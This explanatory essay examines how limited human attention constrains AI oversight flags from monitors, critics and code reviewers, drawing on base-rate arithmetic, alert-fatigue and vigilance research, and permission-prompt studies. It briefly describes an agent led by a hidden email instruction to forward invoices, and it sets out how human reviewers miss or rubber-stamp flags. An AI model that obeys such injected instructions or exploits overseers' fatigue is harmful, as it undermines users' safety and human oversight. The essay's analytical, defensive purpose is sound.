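# Human attention as the limit on AI-generated oversight flags

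## What an AI flag is and what it costs to check

AI systems write a large share of new software, and they also carry out tasks on their own as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the last result. People cannot review all of this work, so companies use other AI systems to review it. When one of these systems finds something suspicious, it raises a flag, which is a message that something may be wrong and a person should look. Software can easily raise thousands of flags, but people have limited time to check them, so much of the value of automated oversight depends on what happens after a flag is raised.

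*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor as a second system that reads an agent's interactions and flags anything harmful. Suppose an agent is sorting a manager's inbox, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. If the agent began to forward them, a monitor that reads its actions would flag the first forwarded invoice, and in some set-ups it would also halt the run.

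An AI critic judges another model's answer, or a single step towards it, and writes down what is wrong. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had critics read transcripts of customer-service and coding agents, mark each step they judged wrong and briefly explain why. Human annotators then checked the marked steps. They agreed with the best critic about where the error was roughly 88% of the time, but about the reasoning only 65% of the time, so a fair number of flags identified a real error but explained it badly.

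An AI reviewer comments on a finished or proposed piece of work, most often a change to code. Programmers submit such a change as a "pull request", and colleagues comment on it before it enters the shared codebase. An AI reviewer adds its own comments, for instance that a new function will crash when it receives an empty list. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer they built at OpenAI that can search the whole codebase and run code. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. These tools are now common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing.

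The labels overlap somewhat (OpenAI's team also calls its code reviewer an "output monitor"), and the arithmetic below applies to all of them. Somebody has to check a language model's flag, because it is a judgement and may be mistaken. This isn't necessary with a compiler, which gives the same answer on the same input every time.

### From detection to repair

Cranor's 2008 computer security paper, *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, describes a warning as a message to a person, who has to notice it, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand it, and know what to do about it. A flag from an AI system follows much the same course. The system raises it, and a comment thread, dashboard or email delivers it. A person then notices it, reads it, judges whether it is right, and acts on it or decides not to.

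Things go wrong at each of these stages. A flag may land in a queue that no one watches. It may also be in plain view and still go unnoticed. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon. A reader may give up halfway through a long comment, or understand the warning but not know what to do next. Cranor offered the framework as a checklist and deliberately left the relations between its parts vague, since people skip some steps and repeat others.

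Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey reported several problems that occurred at least half the time: 39% found AI comments too numerous, 28% found them difficult or slow to verify, 45% saw comments that the code's author had not engaged with, and 54% said the comments missed important issues. A flag that nobody engages with does no more good than a problem the reviewer missed. However, these figures are developers' impressions, and an author may have read a comment, rightly dismissed it and left no trace.

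Losses compound across the stages. If an AI system catches 98% of problems and each of the five later stages succeeds 90% of the time, people end up fixing 58% of the problems.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI flags on payments in the American food-benefit programme and compares the effect of the AI missing more errors with that of human reviewers correcting fewer of the errors it flags. With AI-guided review alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, and 17 also reached it when detection stayed at 80% but reviewers were less successful at correcting flagged errors. Adding ordinary review raised the total to 25 in the first case and 24 in the second. The gain was slightly smaller in the second case because ordinary review can catch errors the AI missed but does not revisit cases it flagged.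 The failed corrections also used up review time.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four quantities determine how many flags a system raises and how many of them are worth checking. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem. Recall is the share of real problems that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all the cases it examines that contain a real problem.

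If a monitor reads a million agent runs and 1 in 10,000 is bad, there are 100 bad runs. With a recall of 98%, the monitor flags 98 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless runs, which adds 9,999 false flags. The total is 10,097 flags, with a precision of just under 1%. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 1,683 hours, or about 17 hours for every bad run found. One person working forty hours a week would need 42 weeks.

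Ten minutes per flag is a modest assumption. The annotators who checked the critics' flags for Pisupati and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service transcript and 30 for a coding one, although they read the whole transcript, which could contain several flags. At 20 minutes per flag, checking the pile would take almost 3,400 hours. Checking doesn't always produce a clear verdict, either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark the steps at which teams of AI agents had gone wrong, and the experts' answers differed in up to about 60% of cases.

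Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the general relation is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Half the flags are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when f = b × r / (1 − b). In the example, f would have to fall about a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.0098%. As a rule of thumb, a monitor with high recall needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the base rate for half its flags to be true.

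| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 9,999 | 1% | 1,683 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% | 183 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 49% | 33 |
| 0.001% | 98 | 10 | 91% | 18 |

The table makes the monitor look better than it would usually be, because a stricter threshold that removes false flags will usually remove some true ones too. Raising recall from 98% to 100% barely helps the checker, since it adds only two true flags and leaves precision at about 1%.

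Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) analyzes the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. A detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have a precision of 58% at the 1 in 100,000 rate, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson believed that with such low precision the security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even on days with enough time to check them all, but had no experiments from computer security to support this.

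People are bad at this arithmetic when they rely on intuition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast-cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. With AI monitors, the likely mistake is to assume that a monitor's precision on a benchmark will hold in deployment. On a test set in which half the runs are bad, the monitor from the worked case would have a precision of 99%. Its precision in the worked case is different only because the share of bad runs is different. Pramod and colleagues point out that benchmarks in their own field contain misuse at a far higher rate than any deployment, so scores that depend on precision reveal little about deployed behaviour.

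A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk over a whole sequence, as the chance that the monitor raises an alarm at any step although the sequence is safe. If a monitor has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each step, and mistakes at different steps are independent, its false-alarm rate over a 100-step run is about 1%, the same as in the top row of the table.

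Similar names can also refer to different measures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, defines its "false-positive rate" as the share of flags on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. That rate divides by the number of flags, whereas a false-alarm rate as used here divides by the number of harmless cases. The two rates can move in opposite directions. With a more structured prompt, one model in that test raised 9 false flags on machine-learning papers instead of 12, which is an improvement for anyone who has to read them. But its total number of flags fell from 131 to 69, so its "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%.

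### When a flag is worth showing

A precision of 20% may be excellent for flags about data loss and intolerable for flags about spelling. Trębacz and colleagues put this into a formula for the value of showing a finding to a developer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The person checking a flag bears the verification cost whether the flag is right or wrong. A wrong flag adds a false-alarm cost, which is the damage the wrong claim does, for instance when a developer changes code that was already correct.

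Write P for the probability that the flag is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the verification cost and F for the false-alarm cost. The value is then P × S − V − (1 − P) × F. Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in P gives P × (S + F) = V + F, and so the break-even probability is

P = (V + F) / (S + F)

Below it, showing the flag costs more than it brings in.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious bug wastes 120 minutes of work if it slips through, its flag takes 10 minutes to verify, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The break-even probability that the flag is right is 15/125, or 12%, so a developer gains on average even if seven in eight such flags are wrong. A remark about style might save 12 minutes and take 5 to verify, with another 5 wasted on a false alarm, which raises the break-even probability to 10/17, or 59%. When a remark takes longer to verify than it could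 save, the break-even probability exceeds 100%, so the remark is not worth showing even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

Since the threshold depends on the kind of finding, a single precision figure for a whole reviewer has limited use. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the panel judged 67% of the leading models' mathematics flags on clean machine-learning papers to be false, but only 3% of their general flags. A sensible policy might show both kinds, but it would need to justify each separately.

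The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described more than once thinking a comment from the AI reviewer was wrong, then finding after an hour of digging that it was right. If V is 60 minutes instead of 10, the break-even point for the serious bug rises from 12% to 52%. This also casts doubt on P, because people estimate precision by judging flags, and a judge who stops after ten minutes will count some true flags as false. OpenAI hired experienced engineers for this work, and Trębacz reported that even they found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct.

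Based on the formula, OpenAI gave precision priority over recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, and they accepted a modest loss of recall to prevent that. Developers now change their code after about half of the reviewer's comments. Depending on its instructions, the model will report only the most critical and certain faults or as many findings as it can. With access to the full codebase and the ability to run code, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

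By contrast, the company tolerates over-sensitivity in the automated checks that grade a model's code during training. No person reads those verdicts, so V drops out of the formula, and the break-even point for the serious bug falls to 4% if the other figures stay the same. How far a system should favour recall therefore depends heavily on whether a person has to check its flags.

At the same V and F, checking flags from the agent monitor with 1% precision breaks even when each bad run caught saves about 26 hours of work. An agent that leaks a company's passwords can easily do more damage than that. By the formula, it is then worth checking all 10,097 flags, which would take 1,683 hours, but the formula doesn't account for whether reviewers have that much time.

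### The review budget

The review budget is the number of hours people have to check flags in a given period. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes that in patent offices, courts and peer review, the number of items times the reviewer time per item must not exceed the reviewer time available. Past that limit, reviewers leave some items unread or look at each one less closely. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites supporting evidence from patent examination. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Hiring helps only to a limited extent if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years.

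The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review, which gives a rough figure for the total time programmers have for it. Most of that time presumably goes on reading the code. If a developer reviews for eight hours a week and spends a quarter of that time on AI flags, they can check twelve flags a week at ten minutes each.

When review time is fixed, the calculation runs in reverse. Pramod and colleagues observe that the people who run a monitor choose its false-alarm rate to fit their capacity for review, and its precision follows from that choice. Suppose a team has 40 hours for the million runs in the worked case, which is enough to check 240 flags. If 98 of these are true, at most 142 can be false, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.014%.

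OpenAI's formula values each flag by itself, as though a minute of checking time were always available and always worth the same. The developer with time for twelve flags can check a thirteenth only by skipping one of the others. The thirteenth therefore has to be worth more than the flag it replaces, which is a much stricter requirement than being worth the time it takes to check. The formula also assumes that the person reads the flag, and the chance of that falls as the number of flags grows. At the extreme, reviewers stop using the flags altogether, as they did in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), where they went back to inspecting the data by hand after an earlier tool gave them thousands of alerts a day.

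An invented example shows how much these omissions can matter. One AI reviewer shows a developer 5 flags with a precision of 60%, and another shows 30 flags with a precision of 20%, so the short list contains 3 real problems and the long list 6. If all the flags concern serious bugs, with the costs given earlier, each flag on the short list is worth 60 minutes by the formula and each flag on the long list 10. Every flag clears the 12% threshold. Each list is worth 300 minutes in total, but someone who cared about recall would pick the long one.

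Suppose the developer reads 90% of the short list and 30% of the long one, and fixes the problem behind every true flag they read. On average, the short list then leads to 2.7 fixed problems and the long list to 1.8, although the long list contains twice as many problems. The developer also spends 45 minutes on the short list and 90 on the long one. By the formula, the flags they read are worth 270 minutes on the short list and 90 on the long one. These results depend on the two reading rates, which are made up. If the developer read 45% of the long list, both lists would lead to the same number of fixed problems, but the long one would take three times as long to check.

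## How volume and repetition change people's responses

The two-list example used invented reading rates. Real rates depend partly on the flags a person has already seen, and they often fall as flags accumulate. Hospitals and security teams call this "alert fatigue", but the term covers several problems. People may get more alerts than they can take in. Most of the alerts may be wrong. The same alert may keep coming back, or real problems may be so rare that nobody expects the next alert to be real.

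All four can occur together. Suppose a coding agent asks its user for permission before each command, and the sixtieth command of the day would delete a database. The user has already answered 59 requests. All were harmless, many looked almost identical, and none gave the user practice at spotting a dangerous one. If the user approves the deletion, we can't tell from the approval alone which of these factors was responsible. The remedy depends on which it was, because removing repeated requests would do little for a user who had correctly learned that such requests are nearly always harmless.

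Published definitions of alert fatigue often merge its causes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security teams, defines it by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the false-positive rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift. A site has alert fatigue when any of these exceeds a limit it has set. But the false-positive rate is a property of the detector, so a site with a noisy detector could meet this definition before its analysts had seen any alerts. A narrower definition counts only a fall in response caused by the number or repetition of earlier alerts. The drop in accuracy comes closest to this, but the survey relies on analysts' own impressions of it.

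### Alerts that are usually wrong

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

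Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. When 25% are true, a student who answers a quarter of them at random reacts correctly to 62.5% of the alarms, counting true ones answered and false ones ignored. A student who ignores every alarm is correct 75% of the time. If missing a true alarm is far worse than answering a false one, answering them all is best. Likewise, under the break-even rule for AI flags, either all or none of the flags that a reader cannot tell apart are worth checking.

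If people treated AI flags as the students treated alarms, adding less precise flags could easily backfire. When a share p of N flags is true and a reader checks that same share, the reader finds N × p² real problems. Doubling the number of flags while halving their precision leaves the same number of real problems on the list, but the reader finds only half as many. In the earlier example, the reader would check 60% of the short list, leading to 1.8 fixed problems, and 20% of the long list, leading to 1.2.

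An AI flag usually comes with an explanation, though, so a reader can pick out the plausible ones and do better than this. People's responses also don't always depend on how reliable the warnings are. In one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. False alarms may also be useful. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) suggest in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that security analysts grow comfortable with a high share of false alarms because these show them what normal activity looks like, although this suggestion is based partly on personal experience.

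### More reminders, and the same reminder again

The most detailed attempt to separate the causes is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of New York health centres from 2010 to mid-2013. The software showed them reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a cancer screening, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, a rate that could hardly fall further, so the results for reminders are clearer.

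Ancker and colleagues estimated the effects of the number of reminders and the share of repeats in one statistical model, holding each constant while estimating the other. They counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats with a 10% lower rate. These effects multiply, so if a clinician accepts 20% of reminders, the model predicts about 14% with one more reminder per visit and about 10% with two more. It also predicts that acceptance would fall by about a third if the share of repeats rose by 20 percentage points.

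The number of patients clinicians saw in a year made no difference, although a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was. Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, in which an alert works well when it is new but becomes less effective as people get used to it. Only one of six newly introduced reminders had an early peak followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and the fall may have occurred because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and an earlier study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

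Clinicians mostly responded to repeated reminders as they had to the original. If they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of the later ones for that patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. Many probably had a reason for the first override that still applied. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting such repeats, and repeated AI flags could be cut too.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not follow what happened when a clinician's alerts increased. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may also have received less relevant ones, and nobody checked the relevance of the more than one million reminders by hand. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload alone. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines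 they took.

The older evidence they review is just as mixed. In a trial of public-health messages, each extra message per week lowered people's odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But a systematic review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. At one hospital, the share of drug alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have begun to read more carefully, but the share could also have fallen without any change in how they treated each alert. If they originally overrode 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they had always overridden, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

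*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. It links weaker responses to alerts that were both frequent and unspecific, so it doesn't separate the effect of volume from that of imprecision. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode a larger share of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study compared the nurses at a single point in time and relied partly on their self-reports.

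Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed, 81% found the alerts excessive and 55% sometimes dismissed them without reading them. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and doctors with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The hospital then removed two kinds of alert that had together interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. The study measured what doctors prescribed afterwards, but not whether they paid more attention to the remaining alerts. After the hospital removed the alert for prescriptions with seven or more drugs, the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point, so even an alert that doctors disliked had apparently been influencing a few of them.

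### Long watches and rare problems

Research on alarms and reminders measures whether people respond to a message. Someone who opens a flag then has to look for a problem, and research on vigilance measures whether people still notice problems when they are supposed to be looking for them.

In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief, occasional signals missed more of them the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Participants detected between about 67% and 85% of the signals at first, and between just over 50% and about 75% by the end of sessions lasting up to two hours. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to concentrate had no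 effect.

The decline has two standard explanations. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may demand stronger evidence before they report anything, a stricter criterion that reduces false reports along with correct ones. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which is at work. *The vigilance decrement* adds that people may stop attending for a while, and that the missing responses then look much like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

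People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they can take as long as they like over each case. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, where about 1% of cases then contained cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the service had missed 30% of the same cancers in daily practice.

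The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference from their daily work. A stricter criterion in daily practice seems to explain some of the extra misses there. False positives were also lower in daily practice, at 20% against 27%, though that difference could be chance. But a stricter criterion probably doesn't explain all the extra misses, because under the simplest model of signal detection, a change of criterion large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false positives to about 10%.

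Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different cause. They randomly assigned people to search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and analysed data from 60 of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The task was dull, with 1,420 displays, and people may not report their own thoughts accurately. Still, the result suggests that some of the extra misses come from lapses of attention rather than a reasonable judgement that a target is unlikely.

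Checking a queue of flags is also a search task, and the precision of the flags is its base rate. In the worked case of a monitor that reads a million agent runs, 98 of 10,097 flags are true, which makes true flags about as rare as the targets the radiologists were looking for. If a person opened every flag but wrongly dismissed 30% of the true ones, they would recognise about 69 of the 98. Nobody has shown that the radiologists' rate applies to AI flags, but the earlier arithmetic was probably too optimistic in assuming that people recognise every real problem they check.

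Some kinds of problem will be much rarer than problems overall. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer used to flags about crashes might similarly overlook a rare flag about a leaked password.

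### The permission-prompt experiment

Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts, a common kind of oversight request. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can prompt the user for approval before running a command. These prompts differ from flags because they may cover routine commands as well as suspicious ones, but for the person answering, they work like a stream of flags with very low precision.

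Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through an outside research vendor. The testers used a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

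Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline in refusals within sessions explains only about 4% of the 910 approvals of the command. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved it. If all 1,053 had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have caught it, 36 more than did. It is unclear from the study whether testers brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, didn't read the prompts, or didn't recognise the danger.

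Anthropic does not say that it randomised the moment of the swap, or the number of prompts before it. If it did not, the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of earlier prompts. Someone who reads every command slowly answers fewer prompts in an hour than someone who approves them at a glance, so the testers who reached 50 prompts could have included more careless people from the beginning. Random assignment would remove that problem, but other things also change with the number of prompts. Testers who had answered 50 had probably worked for longer, and they had more evidence that the prompts were harmless.

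The stakes were also low, since the testers weren't working on their own code, and a person might reasonably approve a destructive command in an environment made for a study. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivated people miss fewer rare targets, so developers with their own work to lose might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

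Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with its classifier, a change that lets the agent run longer without a person. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, and the vendor recorded the approvals. But Anthropic chose the task, the dangerous commands and which results to publish, so an independent replication would be valuable, especially of the decline from 17% to 5%.

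Figures from ordinary use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But a high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt with perfect judgement will still approve 99.9% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work, so they can clearly be critical. But plans differ from permission prompts in several ways besides their number. For example, a user may reject a safe plan because they want the job done differently, but they rarely have such a preference about a routine command.

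Many users now limit the prompts in advance instead of ignoring them one at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI coding agents in public software projects between January and July 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

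Approval rose on average, but not among all the reviewers. About 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues analysed 10,104 comments to see whether they became shorter or vaguer, as they might have if the reviewers had stopped paying attention. They measured variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code and requests for specific changes, and none of these declined steadily. Comments averaged 17.6 words at the beginning and 17.5 at the end. A more flexible comparison, based on a language model's numerical representation of each comment, showed that reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones, but each person's changed in a different direction.

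The steady wording of the comments is only weak evidence that reviewers remained careful, because the analysis leaves out anyone who approved a change after a quick glance and wrote nothing.

Better code from the agents could also explain the rise in approvals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, but they have some evidence against it. When their model included the calendar date, a reviewer's experience still predicted approval, but the date hardly did. If the agents had generally improved, approvals should have risen with the date. Approvals of human-written code showed no clear trend in the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

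Experience can also justify more approvals. A team that has used an agent for months may give it clearer instructions and assign it the jobs it does well, so more of its changes deserve approval. Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of change from a particular agent are safe. The dataset doesn't record whether later approvals let through more defects, so it can't be used to separate these explanations from carelessness.

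By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agent-written code became more common. Over 50% of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues see this as evidence against a gradual loss of oversight, but both trends can be true, since a project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer approves a larger share. They also warn that some of their comparisons reverse under other reasonable choices, such as whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

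### When ignoring flags is sensible

A person who ignores flags may be making a good decision. By the break-even formula, a flag is not worth checking if it is too unlikely to be right, and someone who has seen fifty useless flags has good evidence that the next will be useless too. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly notes that overriding a clinical alert may reflect a duplicate, a known exception or a justified decision, so an override doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from ineffective alerts, because the staff didn't rely on them.

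This objection is strong against evidence based only on override or approval rates, which includes the 97% figure and much of the hospital research. It is weaker against the vigilance studies. A break gives a person no new information about how likely a signal is, so if detection recovers after a break, the earlier decline can't have been only a sensible adjustment. Mind wandering also isn't a decision about probabilities. Even a good decision for an individual can be bad for an organisation. A developer who skips a flag saves ten minutes, but the company bears most of the damage if the flag was right.

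If people ignore flags because they are tired, fewer flags or more breaks should help. But if they have correctly judged that the flags are poor, they will keep ignoring even a small number of them until precision improves.

An experiment could tell the two apart by holding precision fixed and varying the number of flags. Every participant would spend two hours on the same programming work and receive AI flags that take about two minutes each to check. The experimenters would announce the precision in advance, so nobody has to infer it from the flags. They would pay participants for real problems found and charge them for time spent checking, at rates that make a flag worth checking only if it has at least a 25% chance of being right. The last flag would be the same in every group and would identify a real problem.

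| Flags in two hours | Precision | Response to the last flag if number causes fatigue | Response if people discount sensibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | High | High |
| 40 | 50% | Lower | High |
| 10 | 10% | High | Low |

Checking even 40 flags would take only 80 minutes, leaving participants time to spare. This is essential because if they didn't have time to check every flag, skipping some for lack of time would look the same as skipping them from fatigue. Making all the flags different would prevent repetition from affecting the result, and another group could receive the same flag several times to measure the effect of repetition separately.

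Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for AI flags. Anthropic's comes close, because the number of earlier prompts varied while almost all of them were harmless, but Anthropic did not report assigning testers at random and did not tell them how rare dangerous commands were. In security research, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared a group whose alarms were 50% false with one whose alarms were 86% false, which tests the effect of precision. In *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020), 124 students acted as security analysts, and their accuracy differed between two configurations of the alert system. One configuration produced fewer irrelevant alerts and the same relevant ones, so it had both lower volume and higher precision. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026)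 describes a test with 40 participants under a high volume of alerts, but postpones it for lack of resources and ethics approval.

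## Trusting flags too much or too little

People can ignore flags that are right or follow flags that are wrong. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls neglect of a useful machine "disuse" and over-reliance on one "misuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust in AI flags is well calibrated when a person's willingness to follow a flag matches the chance that it is right.

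### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration requires knowing how often a person follows correct flags and how often they follow wrong ones. The gap between these rates shows how well the person distinguishes correct flags from wrong ones.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags followed | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Wrong flags followed | 6 of 40 (15%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
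| Gap | 75 points | 0 points |
| All flags followed | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Both developers accept 60% of the flags, so a company that tracks only acceptance would think them equally good at judging flags. But A fixes 54 real problems and makes 6 needless changes, while B fixes 36 and makes 24, which is about what B would have achieved by picking 60 flags at random.

B's acceptance rate even equals the precision of the flags, as it did for the students in the alarm experiment who matched probabilities. In Lee and See's terms, B has the right amount of trust overall but poor "resolution", which is how finely trust follows differences in reliability. People often use "calibration" loosely for both.

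The gap alone can't distinguish someone who follows every flag from someone who follows none, because both have a gap of zero. A gap of zero may also be the tool's fault. If wrong flags read like right ones, a developer can only tell them apart by checking the code. Calibration is laborious to measure for the same reason, since somebody has to establish which flags were correct. Acceptance rates don't require this work, which is presumably why companies publish them instead.

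### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguished two ways people trust an alarm. They can act when it sounds, which he called compliance, or skip precautions while it is silent, which he called reliance. Someone may ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast, yet still sleep soundly because they take its silence at night to mean there is no fire.

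False alarms mainly damage compliance. *Everyone insane or what?* (pm215, 2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, recalls that the makers of Coverity, a program that scans code for bugs, learned decades ago that when too many reports are wrong, users stop paying attention and probably ignore the genuine ones too. Misses mainly damage reliance, because people start checking for themselves after a detector fails to warn them of a real problem.

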